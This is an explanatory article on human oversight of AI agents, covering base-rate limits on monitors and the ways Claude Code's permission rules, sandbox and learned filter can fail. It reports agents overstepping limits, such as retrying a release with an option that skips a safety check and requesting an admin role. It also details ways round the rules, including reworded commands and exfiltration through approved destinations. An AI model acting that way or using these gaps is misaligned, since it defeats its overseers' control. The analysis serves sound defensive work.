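# Can human oversight keep AI systems to pre-approved behaviour?

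## The claim and how to test it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. It became more important once AI systems began to act as well as answer. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, but an AI agent, a program built on a large language model, carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a file system, and those calls have direct effects. Organisations that deploy agents therefore try to confine them to pre-approved behaviour, meaning actions that a responsible person or body has authorised in advance.

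The claim is that the usual controls, which are software rules, learned filters and human review, can together reliably keep an AI system to pre-approved actions. A software rule is a fixed condition, written by a person, that allows, blocks or holds an action, such as a ban on writing outside a given folder or on payments above a given sum. A learned filter is a trained model that scores each action or piece of content and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Human reviewers look at what the rules and filters hold back, at a sample, or occasionally at everything.

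Lawmakers and developers already rely on this claim. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a coding agent in which a filter now determines by default which commands run, instead of a user clicking through permission prompts. Social media platforms have applied rules, filters and human review to their users' posts for years.

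The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, is among the doubters. EDPS (2025) holds that merely including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the implementation is inadequate or the person lacks control over the system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, are more critical. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". According to the article, people struggle to tell accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones, a human and an AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and a human presence makes the public more willing to accept the system whether or not it improves anything. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux, who worked on the In-Mind article, also helped write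 the framework that the definition below comes from.

As it stands, the dispute has no answer. "Human oversight" covers several different activities, and "reliably" names no quantity.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Effectiveness is measured by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

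That definition requires oversight to be deliberate. A colleague who happens to notice a strange email from the company's agent is useful, but she is not overseeing the agent, because nobody gave her the role, the training or the time. To intervene, an overseer must also understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives someone the responsibility without the power.

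The definition is about harm, whereas the claim is about staying inside an approved set of actions. If an agent opens a file outside its folder to look up a version number, the action is unapproved but harmless. An agent with permission to delete files in its folder could cause harm with an approved action by deleting the only copy of a contract. So a perfect record of conformity would show only that the checks work, and someone would still have to ask whether the approved set was sensible.

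The timing of oversight also matters. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the same seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that distinguished several kinds of oversight. A person can approve an output before it takes effect, monitor the system while it runs with the power to interrupt it, or examine the result afterwards, for instance when someone affected contests it. When approval is required first, nothing happens until someone agrees, so an absent reviewer only delays the action. A system that is merely monitored proceeds by default, and an absent reviewer makes it less safe. An approval requirement also lets everything proceed if the reviewer approves without looking. Review afterwards cannot prevent the action, but it can sometimes reverse it and can change what the system does next.

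Gaube and colleagues include that slower work in their account of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient and is the only overseer who can help that patient. A system designer watches many cases for signs that the model's performance is drifting, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

Gaube and colleagues set out levels of increasing difficulty for what an overseer must achieve. Handover means a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so she must know the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection means she identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy means she overrides the bad outputs and accepts the good ones, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

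Holding an agent to approved actions requires at least error detection. Handover can suffice when the system signals that it needs help, but an agent often gives no signal when it takes an unapproved action. Synergy is much harder. For example, In-Mind's invented diagnostic tool, DocBot, gets 90% of cases right, while doctors get 80%. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of its diagnoses and corrects eight of the ten wrong ones but also overturns 18 of the 90 right ones. The hospital ends up with 80 correct diagnoses, ten fewer than without the review. Review helps only if the doctor corrects more diagnoses than she spoils, and when the tool is usually right, there are far more correct diagnoses to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

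### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe oversight as effective when it "reliably reduces the risks" of using a system. They analyse it with signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers tell a signal from noise. On this view, a rule, a filter and a person all sort actions into those that raise an alarm and those that pass, and each can err by missing a violation or flagging something acceptable.

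Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of all violations that the check catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that really are violations.
- The base rate is how common violations are among all the actions that pass through the check.

Suppose an agent service performs 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are unapproved. The check catches 90% of the unapproved actions and wrongly flags 1% of the approved ones.

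| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unapproved actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The check raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, so its precision is about 0.9%, or one real alarm in 112. At a minute per alarm, a reviewer would need 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to read them all. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a check that never raised an alarm would catch nothing but still score 99.99%, higher than this check's 99.0%.

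With *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When violations are rare, *b* is tiny and (1 − *b*) is nearly one, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% increases precision to about 8%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009% for half of all alarms to be real.

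Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that same rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to detect intrusions does. He also believed that if most alarms were false, the security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, but he did not test this. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

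Recent work on AI agents repeats the result with measured error rates. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. One fairly simple detector caught 77% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. A stronger detector, which read the order of the calls, would reach 24% precision at the 2% rate but catch a somewhat smaller share of attacks.

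Published scores seldom show this, because test sets contain many violations. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. With a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

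Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, so they carry over from a test to a working system better than precision does, though neither is constant. The simple detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be between 3.9% and 11.7%, depending on which kind of harmless session it met.

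Recall can shift in the same way. Anthropic reports that its auto mode filter wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of violations. At the base rate in the worked example, those rates would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 83 true ones. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous cases, found a significantly higher miss rate. Anyone who quotes a recall figure therefore needs to say which violations it covers.

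Some papers also use "false-positive rate" for a different quantity. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. That share is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate. A monitor could flag only one acceptable action in 1,000 and still produce a share that high if violations were rare enough.

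### How many misses are too many

None of this makes a check with 0.9% precision useless. Low precision is a price, and the price in the worked example is 112 reviews for each unapproved action caught, or just under two hours of reading at a minute apiece. If the violation is a stray edit to a document that someone could restore in five minutes, the reading costs more than the damage. If it is a payment to a fraudster, two hours is cheap. (This assumes that the reviewer reads alarm number 9,000 as carefully as the first, which is a large assumption.)

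The harm from the ten misses also depends on whether they can be found and reversed later. If a later review finds eight of them and the organisation can fully reverse those eight, two of the 100 violations stand, and a first check with 90% recall may be adequate. If nobody can reverse the actions, all ten losses are permanent, however good the later review is. An organisation that could tolerate only one permanent loss per million actions would then need 99% recall, and one that could tolerate only one per ten million would need 99.9%.

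Higher recall usually brings more false alarms. As Axelsson points out, a detector that classifies more events as intrusions catches more of the real ones but also misclassifies more of the harmless ones. Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The number of alarms then rises to about 50,000, or some 500 per violation caught. That may still be acceptable for irreversible actions, but it would be unreasonable for every action an agent takes.

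A single tolerable miss rate for "AI" makes little sense, because people already use agents in settings that range "from email triage to cyber espionage" (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Measurement alone can't determine the rate for any one setting either. The legal working group in the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues noted that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, since someone has to decide which losses are bearable and who bears them.

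Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. A deleted file can be restored only while a backup exists, and nobody can recall a confidential message once the recipient has read it. A reversible action that no check catches stays in place, just as an irreversible one does. Reports of a check's recall should therefore include when the check runs. Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had finished, and they note that their recall counts hijacks identified afterwards rather than actions prevented. A check that caught the same 77% before the agent acted would stop those payments from leaving, while an audit the next morning would only identify payments for the organisation to try to recover.

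## Software rules: permissions, sandboxes and runtime checks

Software rules are the most predictable of the three controls. A rule runs before the action, takes almost no computation and returns the same result for the same input. Computer scientists have also worked out the limits of software rules more exactly than those of the other two controls. But a rule applies to the wording of a command, or to the file or server it names, whereas people usually approve a purpose.

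### One action, from request to execution

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug and publish the fix. The language model can't run anything by itself. It produces a request, typically the text of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and an ordinary program around the model handles that request according to rules the model doesn't control. A prompt instruction such as "never publish without asking me" changes what the model is likely to request but not what the program allows.

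The program first compares the request with three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks the request, an ask rule holds it until a person answers, and an allow rule lets it run without asking. The program checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. So if an administrator denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a developer can't allow even the harmless one that lists stored files.

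Say the developer has an allow rule for commands that begin with `npm test` (which runs a project's tests), an ask rule for `git push` (which sends code to a shared server) and a deny rule for `rm` (which deletes files). Four requests then fare as follows:

| Requested command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Runs | The program ignores `timeout`, which only sets a time limit |
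| `npm test && git push origin main` | Waits for a person | One half of the chain matches the ask rule |
| `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/` | Fails | A deny rule still matches when the command sets a variable first |
| `git -C . push` | No rule applies | The text doesn't begin with `git push` |

The command in the last row publishes code just as `git push` does. Anthropic says this kind of deny or ask rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

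When a request matches no rule, the permission mode determines how it is handled. According to Anthropic's guide to the permission modes, auto mode immediately allows read-only requests and edits inside the project folder, except edits to a few protected files. It sends nearly everything else to a learned filter. In manual mode, a person answers most of these requests instead.

A command that gets this far may still run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and machines it can reach. The operating system enforces those limits on the running process and every process it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the limits therefore hold whatever the model chose to run, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. The sandbox would block the oddly written push from the table unless someone had allowed access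 to that server.

By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and can't contact any outside server until someone approves it. But they can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers keep login keys. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files are governed by the permission rules, so the agent could reach a secret file by either route. The University of Vermont tells its users that "a control that covers one path does not automatically cover the other".

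Some gaps depend on configuration. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it outside, which needs approval. An administrator can turn off both fallbacks, but can't stop a developer from adding to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

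A prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic claims in its introduction to the sandbox that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but warns in its guide to isolation methods that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. The first claim holds only as long as no approved destination will accept the stolen data. Developers approve the destinations their work needs, and a large code-hosting site, where anyone can open an account, is an obvious one to approve. The sandbox allows or blocks connections by server name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so if it lets a bug fix through to a site, it will let a stolen key file through too.

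### Lists of allowed and forbidden actions

An allow-list permits only the actions it names, while a deny-list permits everything except the actions it names. Whoever writes either list will eventually forget something. If an acceptable action is missing from an allow-list, the result is a false alarm in which the agent stops and someone has to answer a question or add a line. A deny-list with a missing entry lets the agent take an action that should have been blocked, and nobody is alerted.

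A pattern in a permission rule can easily miss commands it was meant to cover. In one of Anthropic's own examples, a rule for the download tool `curl` that names addresses beginning `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same address under `https`, or the same command with an option placed before the address. On an allow-list, this mismatch causes an unnecessary request for approval, but on a deny-list it would let the download run unless something else stopped it.

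The Claude Code mode that comes closest to literally pre-approved behaviour is almost a pure allow-list. It refuses every request that would otherwise need approval, and runs only what the rules already permit plus some harmless reading. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines and restricted environments, where someone can define beforehand what the agent may do. It suits a nightly job that always runs the same five commands, but it would repeatedly block an agent looking for the cause of an unfamiliar bug.

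One broad entry can also make a whole allow-list permissive. For example, `devbox` runs other commands in a prepared environment, so a rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. A rule that allows any Python program is one short line in the settings file, but it permits nearly everything the user could do on that machine.

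Deny-lists tend to grow. When Anthropic introduced the learned filter in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter's default instructions held more than twenty descriptions of actions to block. The current documentation has about 45, though the two counts may divide the rules differently. Recent additions include requests for the login credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on, and links to public sharing services where the data is contained in the link's address. Unlike a fixed rule, the filter has some latitude in applying these descriptions, so an addition doesn't prove that earlier versions let the action through. The same article concedes, about its list of overly broad permissions, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

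The order of the lists also matters. Docker's agent software has deny, allow and ask lists too, but it checks allow before ask. Suppose a team allows all `git` commands and adds an ask rule for `git push`. Claude Code would ask before every push, but Docker's software would push without asking because the allow rule matches first. A team that moved these rules from Claude Code to Docker's software would no longer be asked to approve pushes.

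Despite these weaknesses, a deny rule persists more reliably than any other way of telling an agent "no", because it sits in a settings file and applies in every mode. A user can also type "don't push" into the conversation, and the filter will treat it as a boundary. But the filter rereads that sentence from the conversation record each time, and a long session may shorten the record and drop the sentence. Anthropic advises users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

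### The specification problem

Even a complete and correctly ordered list can't express most approvals. When a manager approves "publish the fix", she has in mind certain code, a specific destination and a reason for sending it, but the rule contains only the command `git push`. In the standard example, from Anthropic, the same push is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. The specification problem is that people think of what they approve as purposes and acceptable effects, which somebody has to translate into conditions on commands, paths and addresses.

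Better conditions help. Claude Code now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before a push goes out, and passes the answer to the filter. That handles the example, but other cases need more conditions. Login keys and exported user data may not belong in a private repository either, so the filter also needs a condition on where the content came from. Whether a customer list may go to a partner company's private repository could depend on a contract the agent has never read.

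Most of the cases that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log are of this kind. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that fitted a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In a third case, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

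No attacker was involved in these cases, and each command was valid. Anthropic says that by default the fixed rules would neither allow nor block any of them, so all would reach the filter. That is reasonable, because a rule strict enough to stop the deletion would also stop a user who wanted to delete the old branches from the server.

Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. The filter blocked the request. An allow-list containing only the role the task needed would have blocked it more reliably, but someone would have had to write that list for that task before the agent began. Such rules are worth writing when the same narrow task comes up many times, but people tend to give agents more varied tasks.

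### Permitted steps, unapproved results

Most permission rules apply to one request at a time. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent make payments of up to $500 without approval, and the agent makes 20 payments of $450 to one supplier. Every payment follows the rule, but the company has spent $9,000 that nobody approved. A rule that takes earlier payments into account, such as a limit on the total paid to each supplier, would prevent this. It would no longer work if the agent spread the order over several suppliers, which it might do for innocent reasons.

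A payment takes effect when the agent makes it, but some actions take effect later and on another machine. Software projects often contain a configuration file that sets what a build server does with each new version of the code, and the build server holds passwords that the agent doesn't have. The agent is allowed to edit files in its project folder and to push to the repository it is working in. If it changes the configuration file so that the build server sends a password to a new address, and then pushes the change, two permitted steps lead to a leak from a machine outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic has added this pattern to the filter's block list. The filter is supposed to stop the change when the agent commits or pushes it, whether or not that starts a build.

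Sandbox settings can combine badly in the same way. Without limits on network access, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the files it can read. Without limits on file access, it could alter the system to gain network access. Anthropic therefore tells users who loosen one limit to check that they haven't undone the other. This is sound advice, but to follow it, a person adding one harmless-looking exception has to think through all the earlier ones.

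### What a checker can establish before a program runs

Coding agents often write a program and then run it, so it would be useful to check the program first. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general limit on such checks. If some programs have a particular property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, then no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

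No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file outside the project folder. Given any program P that touches no files, a programmer could write a second program that runs P and then deletes a file outside the folder. The second program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether any such P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

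The theorem applies only under strong conditions. It concerns what a program does, so it doesn't prevent a search for the word "delete" in the program's text. It assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, though a real computer has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all. Most importantly, it rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. Someone may still be able to check a particular ten-line script, and most are easy to check.

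The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may return "I can't tell". If the system treats that result as a "no", it runs only programs the checker has cleared, but it also blocks some safe ones. Claude Code does something similar on a small scale. It runs simple read-only shell commands without asking for permission, but doesn't extend this exemption to commands it can't fully analyse. In manual mode, it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

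A stricter scheme, proof-carrying code, requires whoever supplies a program to include a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy. A simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. This check is mechanical, although finding the proof can be very hard. Both approaches need an exactly stated policy, so neither helps with a vague instruction such as "clean up old branches".

### What a monitor can enforce while a program runs

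The other option is to let the program run under a monitor that stops it just before it does something forbidden. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed which policies such a monitor can enforce. His analysis covers firewalls, operating-system access controls and most similar mechanisms, and it also fits permission rules and sandboxes. The monitor checks each step just before the program takes it, keeps a record of earlier steps, and can halt the program. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

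Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Let σ be one run of the program, which is a sequence of steps, and let *p*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable.

- The policy judges each run by itself: the program complies exactly when *p*(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce.
- Nothing that happens later can redeem a bad beginning: if *p* fails for some finite sequence τ, it fails for every continuation of τ.
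- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps: if *p*(σ) fails, it already fails for some finite beginning of σ.

The second condition holds because the monitor cannot predict the program's next step, and the program may stop at any moment. If the steps so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor has to prevent them, even if the next step would have made the run acceptable. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some specific bad thing never happens.

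Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. It permits everything in the first state and everything except sending in the second. A list of forbidden commands can't express this rule, because the rule depends on the order of the program's actions.

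Two kinds of policy fall outside the class. One guarantees that something good will eventually happen, for example that every paying customer will receive the service. The monitor can never establish a violation, because the service may still come however long the customer has waited. The other bans a flow of information, for example by requiring that the program's messages reveal nothing about salaries. Whether a message reveals a salary depends on what the program would have sent if the salary had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that actually happened.

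In practice, people replace such a policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. If an agent isn't allowed to send anything after it opens the salary file, it can't leak the salaries by message, but it also can't send a harmless email, such as one with the canteen menu. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that permits no runs, and this satisfies every safety property because the program never starts.

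He also showed that several monitors running together enforce each of their policies and nothing further. An organisation can therefore build a complicated policy out of simple ones. But adding more rules of the same type doesn't solve the purchasing agent's case, because limits on single payments don't limit the total, however many there are.

The result rests on assumptions about the monitor, and much of the practical difficulty in agent systems comes from meeting them. The monitor must observe every relevant step. To enforce "no sending after reading", someone has to identify every way the program can send, and Schneider remarks that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". `git -C . push` is a mild example of a hidden way to send. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox denies commands write access to the agent's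 own settings files, and the filter's default list includes starting a second agent with its checks turned off.

Finally, the monitor must be able to stop a step that would break a rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this condition precise by dividing actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. A rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can observe the failure and then refuse logins. A rule that every request must receive an answer within three minutes is not enforceable, because the violation happens when the time runs out, and the monitor can't prevent time from passing.

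Schneider had already noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason, so his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) corrected earlier work that had counted some unenforceable policies as enforceable. Basin and colleagues then gave necessary and sufficient conditions for their setting. They also showed that a program can determine whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a regular language, a simple kind of pattern, although the computation may become very large. No program can do this for every policy written as a context-free language, which is a more expressive kind of pattern.

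For an agent that sends email, the monitor therefore has to sit between the agent and the mail server. A monitor that only reads the server's log can't enforce "no customer data leaves by email", however good its rules are.

### Where narrow guarantees hold

Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, shows how much a rule can guarantee under the right conditions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results, so the system will try harmful actions simply because it hasn't tried them before. A shield between the system and its environment either offers the system only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

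To build a shield, the designer writes the safety requirement in formal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. Usually before training starts, an algorithm identifies the situations from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in those situations.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of battery per square and must never run flat away from its charger. It is safe six squares from the charger with seven units left. One more square outwards would leave it seven squares away with six units. It would still have power there, but it could no longer get back, so the shield blocks the move. A monitor without a model would not detect the problem until the robot was already stranded.

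The guarantee holds whatever the robot has learned, even if it is untrained or badly trained, because the robot can make only the moves the shield approves. But it depends on the shield's model being accurate. If a heavy load means that moving one square uses two units and the model doesn't account for this, the robot can end up stranded even though the shield approved every move.

A coding agent has no comparable model of its surroundings, because nobody can write down what every shell command does to every machine it might reach. But some parts of an agent's work are as simple to model as the warehouse. Suppose the purchasing agent can pay only through one function, which keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the month's spending above $5,000. The agent then can't exceed that limit by any sequence of steps, even if its underlying model is confused or compromised.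 The guarantee covers only the amount, because the function can't check whether the company needed what the agent bought.

### How users loosen the rules

In practice, the people who write the rules are often those whose agents the rules interrupt, so they have reasons to make the rules broader than a careful person would. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. Permission prompts stop the work each time they appear, and the quickest way to get rid of them is to write a broader rule.

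In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for a programming language's interpreter, such as Python's, which Anthropic describes as essentially equivalent in practice. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

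It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of rule-writers did so, or roughly 24% of all users. Either way, a large minority of users had an allow-list too broad to serve as a list of approved actions.

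In the same data, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can be quite harmless, since a user who does so for `npm test` has approved only that family of commands. The 62% includes both that user and someone who turned off the prompts altogether, so it can't serve as a measure of recklessness.

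The other figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode without permission prompts. A few heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can do no damage, but the figure doesn't show how many of the sessions ran in one. A session without prompts in a disposable virtual machine may well be safer than one with prompts on a laptop that stores passwords.

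The figures come from Anthropic's announcement that it was making its learned filter the default, and they support the case for that change. But they are based on users' actual settings, which are firmer evidence than a survey of what users say they do. One customer, the software company Gusto, said it adopted the filter because the prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

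Claude Code now suspends the broadest allow rules while the filter is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the filter. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Deny rules stay in force even in sessions that skip the prompts, and an administrator can disable such sessions for the whole organisation. An organisation can therefore enforce a few absolute prohibitions whatever its developers change in their own settings, but only if it can state them as commands and the agent writes those commands in the expected form.

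## Learned filters: how they decide and how often they err

Someone writing a software rule has to state the condition in terms a program can match. A learned filter can work from examples or from a description in ordinary language, so it can check requests whose acceptability depends on what the user meant. But any learned filter lets through some violations and blocks some acceptable actions, and nobody can list in advance which ones.

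### From examples to a decision

Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from sending customer data to outsiders. Its engineers collect several thousand past actions, and reviewers label each one as a violation or as acceptable. The engineers train a model on most of these examples. The model gives each action a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the training program computes a penalty, typically −ln *p* for a violation and −ln(1 − *p*) for an acceptable action. A violation that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total penalty, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce this total. The engineers then test the model on the examples they held back.

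Many newer filters use a general-purpose language model without special training. The model receives a written policy and the item to check, and answers "block" or "allow". The probability it assigns to "block" can serve as the score. Claude Code's filter works from a written policy, which users can edit, but its developers still need labelled examples to measure how often it errs.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are violations, and the company tries three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

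| Block at or above | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 800 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more violations and adds 90 false alarms, about four for each extra violation caught. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only ten more and adds 700 false alarms, or 70 for each. That is worth doing only if the company would accept 70 needless interruptions to prevent one leak. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some acceptable actions score higher than some violations. Telling these actions apart requires a better model or more information about the action.

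### What a score means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation only if the filter is calibrated. In a calibrated filter, about 90% of the items scoring near 0.9 are violations, and likewise for every other score.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety datasets. All six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 13 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B to 37 for Llama-3.1-8B.

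A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a constant, which engineers choose using labelled data. The best constant for Gemma-2-9B was about 6, which turns a confidence of 99% into roughly 68%. Scaling reduced the models' calibration errors by a factor of between 2.8 and 6, but it changed no verdicts because it never moves a score across 50%. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. OLMo had the smallest calibration error of the ranked models but missed the largest share of harmful items, 54%.

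Calibration also depends on the base rate. If half the items in a test set are harmful, an item with a calibrated score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of items are harmful in actual use, and the filter scores each kind of item as before, the same score means a chance of about 8%. A company that sets its threshold by treating the score as a probability has to recalibrate the filter on its own traffic.

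Confidence scores can also determine which items go to a person. When Hu set aside the half of the items with Gemma's lowest confidence scores, the error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest. For OLMo it fell only from 32% to 25%, because many of OLMo's mistakes had high confidence scores.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Hu's results also show how little a single accuracy figure reveals:

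| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 85% | 6% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |

Gemma and gpt-4.1-mini are two percentage points apart in accuracy, but Gemma wrongly flags nearly five times as many harmless items and gpt-4.1-mini misses more than three times as many harmful ones. Which is better depends on the base rate *b* and on λ, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With *F* for the false-positive rate and *M* for the miss rate, the expected cost per item is:

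cost = (1 − *b*)*F* + *b*λ*M*

If half of all items are harmful, Gemma is the better choice when a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold rises to about 120 times if 1% of items are harmful.

The comparison also included guard models, which are language models trained specifically to detect harmful content. On average, they raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but some missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless items and missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 4% of harmless items and missed half of the harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

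These error rates also depend on the prompt. Hu's prompt offered the answers "(A)" for flag and "(B)" for don't flag. Swapping the letters cut Llama's false-positive rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 97% to 33%. In four of the six tests of Gemma and OLMo, the swap reversed which kind of error was more common. Most of the models in the study are small and date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current filters. But a team that changes a filter's prompt should measure both error rates again.

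### Text filters and action filters

A text filter checks a prompt or an answer for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon. An action filter checks whether an agent is allowed to take its next action. Many products use the same kind of model for both, but checking "Refund order 4417" for harmful content doesn't show whether the agent has permission to issue the refund.

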